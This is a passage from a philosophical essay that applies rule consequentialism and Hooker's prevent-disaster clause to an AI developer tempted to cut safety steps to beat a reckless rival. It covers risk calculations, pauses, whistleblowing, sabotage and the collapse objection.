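A developer that skips a promised test breaks its promise and exposes strangers to extra danger. It may also break an industry principle that AI teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards", which Conn (2017) explains in an article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Conn's reason is that organisations racing to be first can grow lax about safety. Anyone who endorsed the principle knew there would be competitors. If competition were enough to release them from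 it, the principle would never apply when it was needed. The same is presumably true of a developer's own safety promises.

Preventing the deaths of a great many people would justify breaking almost any promise, and probably also exposing strangers to some danger. But the developer's own system could cause the same disaster. In the most favourable row of the table, where cutting safety steps raises the developer's chance of being first to 70%, the risk from the rival's system falls from 12% to 6%, but the risk from the developer's own system rises from 2% to 7%. The rule to prevent disasters therefore gives the developer a reason to cut the steps, worth six percentage points, and a reason to keep them, worth five.

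If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, almost any error in the estimates produces an enormous difference in expected lives, in one direction or the other, so the size of that difference is a bad guide to whether the developer should trust it. The remaining one-point reduction in the catastrophe's probability saves 80 million lives in expectation, which can look like the "very much larger difference" that Hooker asks for. But if the chance of being first rises to only 50%, cutting safety steps causes 80 million more deaths in expectation.

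Comparing the harm averted with the harm added seems more informative. Saunders thinks nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times the harms wouldn't be enough for him, but ten times might be if the company was confident that its calculations weren't off by a factor of ten. In the most favourable row, the ratio is six to five, or 1.2. If cutting steps made the developer certain to be first, it would remove twelve points of risk and add eight, a ratio of only 1.5. With these figures for the risk of each system, no gain in speed would bring the ratio near ten.

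A commenter on *Principles for the AGI Race* objected that a tenfold margin would cripple many honest and responsible actors. In what appears to be his own reply, the author dropped the tenfold figure where percentage points of existential risk are at stake. He suggested instead that a company should be 95% confident, after allowing for its own bias, that its action does more good than harm. He would still be suspicious of a company that went ahead when good and harm exactly balanced. The 60% row is such a case, since the total is 14% whether or not the developer cuts its safety steps. Even the weaker standard would require the developer to be 95% confident that cutting them would raise its chance of being first above 60%.

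### How much depends on the estimates

The break-even point is easy to work out in general. Let *r* be the risk if the rival is first, *s* the developer's own risk with its steps kept, and *c* its own risk with its steps cut. Let *f* be its chance of being first with the steps kept, and *g* its chance with the steps cut. Keeping the steps gives a total risk of *r* − *f*(*r* − *s*), and cutting them gives *r* − *g*(*r* − *c*). So cutting lowers the total only if

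*g* / *f* > (*r* − *s*) / (*r* − *c*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 15/10, or 1.5, so cutting safety steps must make the developer more than 1.5 times as likely to be first, raising its chance from 40% to more than 60%.

Small changes in the other estimates shift that threshold a lot. If the rival's risk is 15% rather than 20%, the developer's chance of being first must exceed 80%, so cutting steps does harm even in the most favourable row. If the rival's risk is 30%, a chance just above 50% is enough. If the developer's own risk with its steps cut is 12% rather than 10%, the threshold is 75%. If that risk is 15%, the threshold is 120%, so cutting steps could never help.

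The developer is badly placed to make any of these estimates. To estimate its chance of being first, it must know how far along a secretive rival is. Saunders warns companies against racing because they assume the contest is close without having checked. He adds that a competitor just behind may be unable to overtake if it got there by copying the leader. Judging from published benchmark results, he thinks the Western labs are fairly close, but he finds it less clear how good each of them is. Estimating the rival's risk is harder still, because that risk depends on tests and safeguards that outsiders can't see. Even if the rival is less careful, the developer has to estimate how much less.

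The developer's own risk after cutting the steps may be the hardest thing to estimate, because the skipped tests would have informed that estimate. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a company might have that its system is safe. Failing to bring out dangerous behaviour in extensive testing ranks fairly high. An argument that no independent person has examined ranks near the bottom, just above the general impression that a system seems fine. A developer that skips tests to win therefore has weaker evidence just when it needs to know whether its risk is 10% or 12%.

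The developer's bias in its own favour will also push these estimates towards cutting safety steps. Saunders doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers, and wants people without a conflict of interest involved in the decision. The pressure extends well beyond the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%.

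So the clause doesn't permit the careful developer to cut its safety steps in any case the developer could recognise. Cutting them could sometimes do much more good than harm. For example, if the rival were 90% likely to cause a catastrophe and cutting steps raised the developer's chance of being first from 40% to 90%, the total risk would fall from 56% to 18%. A rule consequentialist should admit that breaking the promise would be right in that case, if nothing permissible would work. But the developer would need strong evidence for those numbers, and it won't have that evidence if it has stopped testing its own system and can't see inside its rival's.

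### What the developer could do instead

In the example, the rival is first 60% of the time, so each percentage point cut from its risk lowers the total risk by 0.6 of a point. Cutting safety steps lowers the total by one point in the most favourable row. Reducing the rival's risk from 20% to about 18.3% would lower it by the same amount, without breaking a promise or adding any danger.

Warning a regulator might do much more. If an inspection forced the rival to restore some safeguards, and this lowered its risk to 15%, the total risk would fall from 14% to 11%. A warning with only a one-third chance of achieving that three-point drop would match the best result from cutting steps. The developer should at least find out whether the warning has worked before it considers cutting steps as well. If the warning has worked, cutting steps would raise the total risk from 11% to 11.5%, even with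 a 70% chance of being first.

A developer could also share its safety work, since a reckless rival might refuse to run expensive tests but accept a ready-made safeguard that doesn't slow it down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes making companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety and publish nearly all of the resulting code and findings. The publication rule is mainly meant to stop companies from passing off capabilities work as safety work, but it would also let competitors use the results. Safety techniques may also make systems more useful, which would help the rival win. Suppose that shared work lowered the rival's risk to 17% but raised its chance of being first from 60% to 70%. The total risk would be 13.4%, still lower than the 14% without sharing.

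The developer could also offer to pause if others do. According to an article in Lawfare, one lab says it is prepared to halt development of its most important products if its competitors verifiably do the same. The article describes this as perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but also as the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of the idea. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could hire the same auditor and all pause if any one model failed the auditor's tests. Or the law could require them to test their models and pause if they found dangerous capabilities.

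In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic urged its competitors to work out a way to pause together. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) quotes it as saying that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause". The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* notes that, among other gaps, labs can't confirm that their rivals have stopped and no organization has the standing to call a pause. A reckless rival may also refuse, so the careful developer can't count on a voluntary pause. But offering one takes little effort and breaks no promise, and a legally required pause doesn't need the rival's consent. Saunders argues that companies should try negotiating even if they expect it to fail, because it requires little compared with racing and because not trying guarantees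 failure.

Finally, the developer could join the rival. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Saunders thought this commitment seemed mostly unrealistic, and it wouldn't apply to a reckless rival. In the example, joining the rival beats competing with it only if the careful developer's people could bring the joint system's risk below 14%. That depends on how much say they would have. Saunders writes that he proposed changes to those in power at OpenAI, felt that they ignored him, and eventually resigned. This is only one person's account, but it illustrates how careful people inside a company can fail to change its course.

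Some of these alternatives would lose the developer a great deal of money, or its lead. Woollard gives a reason to doubt that the limit on self-sacrifice excuses it from trying them. She discusses Bob, who can save a child only by letting a trolley destroy his Bugatti. She thinks Bob must give up so much partly because the car itself contributes to the problem, since without it he would have no objection to diverting the trolley. In the same way, part of the careful developer's difficulty is that it has a product and a lead to protect. It can hardly justify putting strangers in danger by saying that pausing would be too great a sacrifice.

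### Preemption, from warning to sabotage

Some ways of acting against the rival break no rule. The careful developer can tell a regulator what is publicly known about the rival's safety record, or hire the rival's best researchers. Saunders wonders whether the United States could have attracted the scientists capable of building an atomic bomb and then not built one. The developer doesn't need the disaster clause to justify any of this, so the hard cases begin when it would have to break a promise.

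Suppose the careful developer signed a confidentiality agreement for a joint project, and learned through the project that the rival has stopped testing its models for dangerous capabilities. Telling a regulator would break its promise, but the threatened disaster is easily large enough to justify that. Woollard notes that for Hooker even one death counts as a disaster relative to the rule against a soldier's deserting his post, which seems a weightier duty than keeping most confidentiality agreements.

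Whether the developer needs to break its promise is harder to judge. It could first ask the rival to report itself, or ask the regulator to inspect the rival without saying why. If neither would work in time, the developer can give the warning only by breaking the promise. This does not add to the risk of catastrophe. If the developer has misunderstood what it saw, an inspection will show this, and the rival will have lost some time. The main drawback is that companies may become warier of sharing information, including information about safety. The clause supports this breach more clearly than any of the others, and because it normally requires what it permits, the developer would probably have a duty to give the warning.

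Some agreements may not need the prevent-disaster clause to override them. Saunders describes how OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity, in some cases worth millions of dollars, unless they signed agreements not to say anything negative about the company. He points out that the company could have fired a dissenting member of its safety group and then used such an agreement to stop them from talking to the public or the government. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo these arrangements. A code chosen for its good consequences presumably wouldn't protect promises to stay silent about serious dangers to the public, at least when the listener is a public authority.

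Exposing the rival in public is harder to justify. Nobody checks the claim before it spreads, and if it is false, the developer has damaged a competitor and profited from it. Technical details could help other companies build the same system. Even news of how capable the system is could convince others that the goal is within reach and draw them into the race. The developer can avoid most of this by publishing only that the rival has skipped its tests. Public exposure is necessary only if regulators have no power to act, or have heard the warning and done nothing, and in those cases the clause could permit it.

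Sabotage breaks the law and rules against deceiving people and destroying their property, and it may injure the rival's staff or people who depend on its services. Judged only by expected risk, though, it can look better than cutting safety steps. If sabotage delayed the rival enough to give the careful developer a 60% chance of being first with all its steps in place, the total risk would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%, which is lower than in any row of the table.

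But the rival might realise it is under attack and abandon its remaining precautions. If its risk then rises above 27.5%, the sabotage has done more harm than good. The developer can't submit its plan to independent review, as Saunders's principles would require, without revealing it, and it can't undo the damage if it has misjudged the rival. In the example, a successful warning also brings the total down to 11%, so sabotage isn't necessary while a warning might still work.

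The theory would allow sabotage in some imaginable cases. If a catastrophe were nearly certain, no authority could act, and harmless sabotage would definitely prevent it, the developer would be in much the same position as the person lying to the murderer at the door. But a company could wrongly persuade itself that it was in this position. Saunders thinks that sabotage might be better than a dangerous race if one party is behaving recklessly, and he cites the wartime operations against heavy water production in Norway. But he doesn't condone it today, or by anyone other than a government.

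In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect rival states to sabotage its projects, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Sabotage is supposed to be mostly unnecessary, because each state knows that a bid for dominance would provoke it.

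A company could not use this argument. Deterrence works only if the target knows about the threat beforehand. A company that publicly threatened to sabotage its competitors would soon be in court, and one that acted in secret would deter nobody. States also have some claim to act for the people in danger, and they can negotiate with each other about which projects would provoke a response. A rule consequentialist could ask whether general acceptance of such a rule among states would have good consequences. It might not, since a state might strike on bad information or start a war, but at least the rule's effects would depend on everyone knowing it.

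### May a careful developer stay at the frontier?

The developer's most basic choice is whether to build the dangerous technology at all while a reckless rival is building it. There has been a long public dispute about this choice in the case of Anthropic, which has said that if others are going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better for safety-focused companies to be among the leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he thinks that if careful companies refused to build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would end up controlling it, but that building it too quickly would be reckless. Anthropic has tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

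Amodei's most recent wording puts more weight on how companies build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In a world where many actors can build powerful AI, he therefore concludes, "the 'how' matters enormously". According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation that is needed. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China.

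The worked example partly supports this argument. If the careful developer stops, the rival is certain to be first and the risk is 20%. If the developer builds with its safety steps in place, the risk is 14%, because its presence removes eight points of risk from the rival's system and adds two from its own. That four-to-one ratio is better than any that racing or cutting safety steps reaches in the table. But it depends entirely on the developer being safer than its rival, and cutting safety steps reduces that advantage from fifteen points to ten. The argument for staying at the frontier therefore doesn't justify doing whatever it takes to stay there.

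In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Samin rejects the argument altogether. He writes that dozens of people at Anthropic work on making its models more capable because they think keeping the company at the frontier does good on balance, though they wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are wrong about the balance. He also argues from ordinary professional ethics in safety-critical fields that a company shouldn't keep releasing the most advanced version of a technology if its own staff, including its chief executive, see a double-digit percentage chance that it will cause human extinction.

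One commenter under Samin's posts defended Anthropic by arguing that someone there might put the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. That person might also think that being at the frontier makes Anthropic's safety research and political advocacy more effective, and that competitors would copy its precautions so as not to look unsafe. Someone replied that the comparison leaves out the probability that Anthropic is first and the probability that the others don't build AGI afterwards, and added that by default they would.

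This objection seriously weakens the worked example, which assumed that only the first system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that each company builds its system even if the other finishes first, and that each system carries its own independent risk. The total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%, if the careful developer keeps its safety steps, 28% if it cuts them, and 20% if it doesn't build at all. Being first no longer matters, so cutting steps can only increase the risk. Even careful building is worse than stopping, unless the developer also makes its rival safer. If its example and research reduced the rival's risk from 20% to 15%, the total would be 19.25%, slightly lower than if it had stopped.

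The case for staying at the frontier therefore depends on either the first company to arrive being able to keep the next one from causing a catastrophe, or a leading company being able to make its rivals more careful. Making rivals more careful doesn't obviously require being in the lead, since a company some way behind could also publish its safety research and set an example.

Stopping might also affect the rival. If the careful developer's withdrawal alarmed the public or led governments to act, and the rival's risk fell below 14% as a result, stopping would be better than careful building even on the original assumptions. Commenters on Samin's posts disagree about how likely that is. One doubted that Anthropic stopping alone would lead to meaningfully better outcomes. Another thought that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, they could plausibly delay AGI by five to ten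 years because other companies mostly follow their lead, and that getting one of them to stop would be a step towards that.

A commenter who shares Samin's opposition to the company's work claims that other people's wrongdoing creates no exception. He agrees that consequences are what ultimately matter, but thinks people who can't calculate them well do better by refusing to cross certain lines. In his example, an assassin is going to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other. If you do it, you should still be prosecuted for murder. He thinks the same goes for building a machine that could cause extinction, even if you are slightly more likely than your competitors to pull back in time.

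His opponent answered that common-sense morality allows exceptions, for instance when people consent to a risk or when somebody attacks you. He proposed another for cases where a bad outcome may well happen anyway. If you believe you can make it less likely, even after allowing for your own biases and overconfidence, he thought you may take actions that also increase the danger in other ways. He compared this to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic replied that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and that nobody has asked the public for theirs.

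Hooker's clause doesn't fully support either the critic or the opponent. The critic is right that the rival's wrongdoing doesn't release the developer from its rules, and the assassin's offer fails because saving one life isn't enough to justify killing someone. But the clause allows a developer to cross a line when only that would prevent a large enough disaster, so it can't support an absolute ban on building. The opponent's exception is much looser than the clause. It doesn't require other means to have failed, and any reduction in the probability of disaster seems to be enough. In the worked example, it would permit racing whenever the developer thought its rival was less than one-third likely to respond, and cutting safety steps whenever the developer thought this would raise its chance of being first above 60%.

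The opponent also doubted that appealing to rules settled anything. He thought his set of rules had better consequences, and other people disagreed, so in his view they were still arguing about consequences, in this case the consequences of rules.

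## Whether a rival-based exception turns the theory into act consequentialism

The commenter suspects that an argument about rules is really an argument about consequences. The collapse objection, which David Lyons developed in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), is an older and more exact form of this suspicion. If it succeeds, Hooker's theory requires the same acts as act consequentialism, and a developer wondering whether to break its safety rules could ignore codes of rules and just estimate what would happen if it broke them.

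### Don't steal, except when...

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection using the rule against stealing. Suppose a poor man is getting wet, and stealing a rich man's spare umbrella would do slightly more good than not stealing it. If rule consequentialism picks rules for the good that comes from following them, it seems to have to prefer "don't steal, except spare umbrellas from the rich when it's raining" to plain "don't steal". Every other occasion when stealing would do more good is a reason to add another exception. Once the rule has all of them, it forbids stealing only when stealing would fail to do the most good. The same reasoning applies to rules about promises and lies, so the finished code requires whatever act consequentialism requires. Since act consequentialism can be stated in one sentence, the code seems pointless.

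Hooker replies that this argument ranks rules by how much good comes from complying with them, whereas his theory ranks them by how much good comes from teaching and accepting them. People who have learned a rule with a long list of exceptions will be tempted to think an exception applies whenever stealing would suit them. Owners know this, so they worry about their property. A long list is also hard to teach to each new generation. The best code therefore has fairly simple rules, and it will sometimes forbid an act that would have done the most good.

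The prevent-disaster clause is one more exception, but Hooker denies that it starts rule consequentialism's collapse into act consequentialism. He argues that the clause applies only when far more is at stake than a slight gain, so it should apply rarely.

The rival exception threatens to turn the theory into act consequentialism on the own-breach reading, under which the developer must ask what its breach would do to the risk, as an act consequentialist would. A permission that depended only on the rival's conduct would not have this effect, because it would let the careful developer cut its safety steps even when this made a catastrophe more likely, which an act consequentialist would condemn. This happens in the worked example if cutting them only raises the developer's chance of being first from 40% to 50%.

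### Arneson's near-disasters

Richard Arneson, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, admires Hooker's defence of the theory but doubts that Hooker can limit the clause as he wants. In a passage that Woollard quotes from Kahn's paper, Arneson (2005) asks: if it is irrational and wrong to follow the ideal code when this leads to disaster, why isn't it also irrational and wrong when this leads to a near-disaster?

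Suppose that, for some rule, a disaster starts at 100 deaths. Letting 99 people die to keep the rule looks hardly better than letting 100 die, so the clause should apply to 99 deaths as well, and then to 98. The same reasoning seems to extend the clause to the smallest loss, and a rule to prevent every loss is close to act consequentialism.

Kahn thinks the ideal code draws a line somewhere, and Woollard thinks the line is vague. On either view, Arneson can still ask why anyone should accept a serious loss that falls just short of the line. A rule consequentialist can answer by considering who would use a permission to break the rule in such cases. Suppose that breaking a certain kind of promise always does 10 units of harm, through disappointment and lost trust. If the person has judged correctly, breaking it also averts some larger loss, and if she has misjudged, it averts nothing. If half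 the people who would claim the permission have misjudged, the average gain from each use is half the loss minus 10, so a general permission does more good than harm only when the loss is greater than 20.

Suppose someone has excellent evidence that she is one of those who have judged correctly. Breaking the promise would do good whenever it averted a loss greater than 10. If the loss is 15, act consequentialism requires her to break it, while the best code requires her to keep it, because the code can't permit her to break it without permitting the others to do so too. If everyone judged perfectly, both thresholds would be 10 and the two theories would agree.

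One reason for the clause to stop short of near-disasters is that people often misjudge them. But Arneson could fairly reply that this is hard on the person who judges correctly, because she lets a loss of 15 happen only because other people would misuse a permission that she would use well.

### Is it inconsistent to keep the rule?

From the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s, most philosophers thought that rule consequentialism could not solve this problem. If it allowed exceptions wherever they did good, it collapsed into act consequentialism. If it didn't, it was incoherent, because it chose rules for their good consequences but forbade breaking them even when that would have the best consequences.

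Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that Hooker's version is either inconsistent or not purely consequentialist. If only good consequences matter in the end, a theory that forbids the act with the best consequences is inconsistent. If something else matters too, such as fitting our moral convictions, the theory has a non-consequentialist value at its base, and Card calls it "desperately unmotivated" as a form of consequentialism. He thinks the tie-break in favour of conventional morality suggests that Hooker gives our convictions some moral value. He also objects that Hooker doesn't explain precisely how the exception for disasters fits with the rest of the theory.

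Hooker can answer the complaint about disasters fairly easily, since the clause enters the code in the same way as the rule against stealing. He published a reply to Card the same year, and the Encyclopedia explains the defence he relies on. Both charges assume an overriding commitment to maximise the good, and Hooker denies that the theory or its followers have one. The theory uses consequences to choose rules and rules to judge acts, and it doesn't otherwise require anyone to maximise the good. Someone who accepts it may want to act in ways she can defend impartially, and think that following impartially justified rules is the way to do that. She doesn't contradict herself when she keeps a rule even though breaking it would do slightly more good.

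Hooker acknowledges that this defence works less well for people who became rule consequentialists because they cared about consequences. He argues for the theory on other grounds, mainly that it matches our moral convictions and ties them together better than its competitors do. A developer who has safety rules only to prevent a catastrophe is closer to the people who came to the theory because they cared about consequences.

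Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, thinks Hooker has defeated the usual form of the objection, but restates it in terms of moral reasons. Suppose the code forbids the act that would do the most good. Rule consequentialists appeal to maximising the good when they select rules, which suggests that more good is better. If facts about what is good also give us moral reasons, we seem to have most moral reason to do the forbidden act. A rule consequentialist can deny one of these steps, for example by claiming that some moral reasons don't depend on how much good an act does, but then she has to explain where those reasons come from. Rajczi concludes that the problem is a serious drawback but not a fatal one, and that we should compare the theory as a whole with its competitors. That seems right for cases like the loss of 15, but it is harder to accept when keeping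 the rule may lead to thousands of deaths.

### Eight billion lives

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so lowering the risk by about an eighty-millionth of a point would prevent one expected death. Preventing one death is enough to justify breaking an ordinary promise. If expected deaths count for as much as certain ones, the developer could therefore break an ordinary promise whenever doing so lowered the risk by at least that much.

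Almost everything that a company building dangerous AI does might change the risk by more than that, including which results it publishes, whom it hires, and whether it makes a tired engineer cancel a holiday she was promised. The prevent-disaster clause was supposed to apply rarely, but it would apply to the company's decisions constantly. And because the clause normally requires what it permits, the company would have to make the engineer cancel her holiday.

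Hooker's other conditions don't prevent this. The developer may break a rule only if no permissible act would reduce the risk as much, but an act consequentialist would also have no reason to break the rule if a permissible act worked as well. Hooker also requires a very large difference in expected value, and the difference between 80,000 lives and a holiday is large enough. The limit on self-sacrifice concerns only what the developer itself must give up. So in this field the clause in effect requires the developer to do whatever makes a catastrophe least likely. Act consequentialism also counts smaller goods, but they would seldom change its verdict when this much is at stake.

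Hooker's reply to the ordinary collapse objection is weaker here, because it depends partly on how hard it is to teach people a long list of exceptions. "Make a catastrophe as unlikely as you can" is a short rule, and even if it needed many refinements, only AI developers would have to learn them. They are a small group of trained adults who, like pilots or surgeons, already learn complicated procedures. The general code could require everybody to follow the best rules for their own profession.

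In Hooker's example of two codes, the more complicated one lost only because teaching it was such a burden. If only a small profession had to learn it, and that were no more of a burden than teaching the simple code, it would win by 5 units.

Hooker's 2005 formula, which Woollard quotes, ignores any generation born after a development that makes complex or demanding codes much easier to internalise. Without this restriction, a change in human nature that made learning easier could push the best code towards endless exceptions. But ordinary professional training isn't a new development, so the restriction doesn't seem to cover it. Some versions of rule consequentialism already allow different rules for small groups, and their supporters would find it even harder to reject a special code for developers.

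Temptation and the loss of trust remain as reasons against fine-grained exceptions, and both are probably stronger than usual for developers. The size of the disaster doesn't affect whether the permission does more good than harm, because it scales the benefits and the harms equally. The balance depends on how often the developers who use the permission are right, and on how much they lower or raise the risk each time. In the worked example, cutting safety steps lowers the risk by one percentage point if it makes the developer much faster, and raises it by one point if it makes the developer only a little faster. Suppose that four in ten developers who claim an exception become much faster and six become only a little faster. Each use then raises the risk by 0.2 points on average, which is 16 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. If it would kill 8,000, the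 average would be 16 expected deaths, and the permission would still do harm.

### A minimum probability and better evidence

A natural repair, which would let the tired engineer take her holiday, is to exclude very small changes in risk. The clause might apply only if the breach lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least one percentage point and independent reviewers would accept the evidence for this.

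Many people share the feeling behind this. A forum post, *Is existential risk a useless category?*, quotes Olle Häggström, who wrote in 2016 about Nick Bostrom's conclusion that a minuscule reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe can matter more than saving a million lives. Häggström found it hard to fault the reasoning, but felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking it literally as a guide to policy. It reminded him of the old saying about making an omelette. (The author of the post does think the reasoning has a flaw.)

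But unease doesn't determine where to put the minimum, so Arneson's question arises again. A reduction of 0.9 points is worth 72 million lives, and it seems arbitrary to ignore them because the reduction is less than 1 point.

Small estimates are unreliable, but that alone does not justify a minimum. If the developer's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, acting on them will still do good on average, and a minimum will waste lives. A minimum is justified if the estimates are biased. Suppose they are always two points too favourable to whatever the developer wants to do. Then an estimated gain of one point is really a loss of one, an estimated gain of two is really no gain, and only larger estimated gains are worth acting on. The minimum should therefore be about as large as the bias.

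So the minimum needn't be arbitrary, although its exact position will be rough, like the 70 miles per hour on Woollard's motorway. It is also easy to evade by combining breaches. Ten breaches that each lower the risk by 0.3 points all fall below a minimum of one point, but a single plan that includes all ten lowers it by about three. The code would have to define what counts as one breach, and a company with good lawyers could probably get round most definitions.

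### A public rule for every developer

Another repair starts from a view many rule consequentialists accept, that a moral code must be fit to be public knowledge. As with Kahn's definition of a disaster, a developer would have to suppose that everybody had the permission, but it would also have to suppose that everybody knew about it.

This seems to rule out most versions of the rival exception. Two developers may each sincerely think the other is reckless, so a permission for one is a permission for both. In a village where everyone catches just enough fish with small nets, one villager could use a large net and share the extra income without doing harm, but if everyone used large nets, the fish would run out. Similarly, a developer that cuts safety steps to overtake a rival loses much of its advantage once the rival does the same.

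The obvious objection is that the reckless rival will ignore any rule we write, so it may seem irrelevant to ask what would happen if every developer accepted one. Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* describes the general problem that some rules would be excellent if everyone followed them but are extremely poor guides when some people don't. Pacifism, for example, works well among pacifists but badly among aggressors.

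Hooker's version of the theory partly answers this, because it assumes that only about 90% of people accept the code. If each of ten developers independently had a 90% chance of accepting it, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did not. The best code must therefore include rules for how nine developers should deal with a reckless tenth.

With the risks from the worked example, it shouldn't let the nine cut their safety steps. Suppose all ten are equally likely to be first and only the first system matters. If the nine keep their steps, the total risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%. If all nine cut them, the total is at least 10%, even if the tenth then has no chance of being first. If instead every developer builds a system and the risks are independent, cutting the steps raises the total from about 50% to 69%.

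But these results depend on most developers being careful. In the original example there were only two, and the reckless one was more likely to be first. The Encyclopedia reports Holly Smith's point that the effects of a code accepted by 90% also depend on what the other 10% accept and do. If the minority contains the developer in the lead, a rule chosen for a world of nine careful developers and one reckless one may be a poor guide. Requiring the exception to be public prevents a developer from making a special rule for itself, but it doesn't rule out a rival whose recklessness makes the public rule disastrous.

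### An outside judge

The code might instead let a developer break a safety commitment only if an independent body agreed that the breach would greatly reduce the risk and that no permissible action would. Temptation would matter much less, because the people making the judgement wouldn't profit from the breach. Outsiders would also have more reason to trust the developer's other promises.

It is less clear that the exception would stay narrow. Once a competent judge is in place, why shouldn't it approve any breach that lowers the risk, however slightly? The judge might also be unavailable, or need a month to decide when the rival will finish in a week. A sensible person might therefore add an emergency exception that lets the developer act first and explain itself afterwards. After a few such additions, the developer would again be deciding for itself when to break its rules.

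Each addition has to pass the same test, though, and some will fail. Letting an outside judge approve a breach probably reduces mistakes, but letting a developer act before the judge has decided brings back the temptation the judge was there to remove. So a rule consequentialist can accept the judge and refuse the emergency exception without being arbitrary. If the judge proves very reliable, the code might give it more freedom, and the judge's decisions might come to resemble those of a well-informed act consequentialist. But the developer would still have to keep its commitments when it disagreed with the judge, even if the developer was right.

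A more practical worry is whether the judge would ever need to approve a breach. It would first have to inspect the rival to learn how dangerous the rival is. A body with the power to inspect the rival may well have the power to stop it, and then the careful developer wouldn't need to break its rules. The exception would matter mainly when the judge could learn about the rival but had no authority over it, perhaps because the rival was in another country.

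### Accepting the collapse in one field

Someone might not mind if rule consequentialism and act consequentialism agree about dangerous AI, since they would still disagree about umbrellas, white lies and most of ordinary life. The employee who left work early would still be right to tell her boss the truth. Minimising the probability of catastrophe might even seem the right instruction for a company that could kill everybody.

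This would give up the theory's protections where someone most needs them. Suppose the careful developer could lower the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point by having one of its rival's engineers killed. In expectation this would save 80,000 people. Hooker thinks it takes a much larger disaster to justify seriously harming an innocent person than to justify breaking a promise, but 80,000 deaths may well be large enough. Critics have long objected that act consequentialism would permit murders like this one, and avoiding that objection was a large part of the reason for preferring rule consequentialism.

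The collapse would also be hard to confine to AI. Scientists who work with dangerous viruses and officials who handle nuclear weapons can change the probability of a catastrophe by far more than an eighty-millionth of a point. Perhaps a journalist can too by breaking a confidence, or a voter by lying to a neighbour about a candidate. If expected deaths count in full however small the probability, the clause will apply to many people who have nothing to do with AI. A rule consequentialist who accepts the equivalence for AI would need a reason why it doesn't hold elsewhere, and any such reason would probably also rule it out for AI.

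### Refusing every exception

A code with no exceptions to its safety commitments would avoid the collapse into act consequentialism, but it would bring back rule worship. In the most extreme case so far, where cutting safety steps lowered the total risk by 38 percentage points, a developer that kept its steps would accept about 3 billion extra deaths in expectation. The charge of incoherence would also be strongest there, since the code would forbid an act that prevents most of the harm the safety steps were meant to avert.

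An absolute ban would also fail Hooker's own test, at least if such cases are at all likely. Suppose the code allowed breaches only in cases that looked this extreme, and only one claim in ten was correct. Each justified breach would lower the risk by 38 points, so the permission would do more good than harm unless a mistaken breach raised the risk by more than about 4 points on average. When the possible gain was only one point, more than half the claims had to be correct if a mistaken breach raised the risk as much as a justified one lowered it. The same reasoning can therefore support an exception for enormous reductions in risk and oppose one for small reductions. Hooker describes the prevent-disaster clause in roughly this way, although here the need for a very large difference follows from how often people make mistakes.

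A recent hybrid theory tries to avoid both dangers by combining act and rule consequentialism. It uses two measures of value. The first, the ordinary one, is mostly about well-being and picks out the best code of rules. The second adds to the first that it is good, relative to a particular person, that she has acted from a virtue such as trustworthiness. The best code settles what the virtues are, so it helps to determine how good each act is on the second measure. The right act is the one with the most value on that measure, so the theory has the structure of act consequentialism. It isn't rule consequentialism in the usual sense, because breaking the best code isn't always wrong.

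The theory gives plausible answers in familiar cases. A parent who has promised to take her two children to the park should keep the promise, even if taking the neighbours' three children instead would produce slightly more well-being, because being trustworthy adds enough value to outweigh the difference. A surgeon shouldn't kill one person to give his organs to five others. But if ten people have fallen off a ship and nine of the ten passengers on deck won't throw lifejackets, the tenth should throw one to everyone in the water, even though her fair share was only one. The theory can also explain why she has a reason to follow a rule, which Rajczi thinks is difficult for ordinary rule consequentialism.

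The hybrid theory doesn't help much when 8 billion lives are at stake, because its recommendations depend on how much value there is in acting from a virtue. If there is very little, it recommends the same acts as act consequentialism, and if there is a great deal, it recommends the same acts as rule consequentialism. In the surgeon's case, refusing to kill must be worth more than the four extra lives that killing would save. Suppose the careful developer could lower the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point by breaking a safety promise. For keeping the promise to be right, it would have to be worth more than 80,000 lives. But then it would also seem right to keep the promise when breaking it would save 79,999 people from certain death, which is absurd. The hybrid theory would need some further reason to give less weight to tiny reductions in probability.

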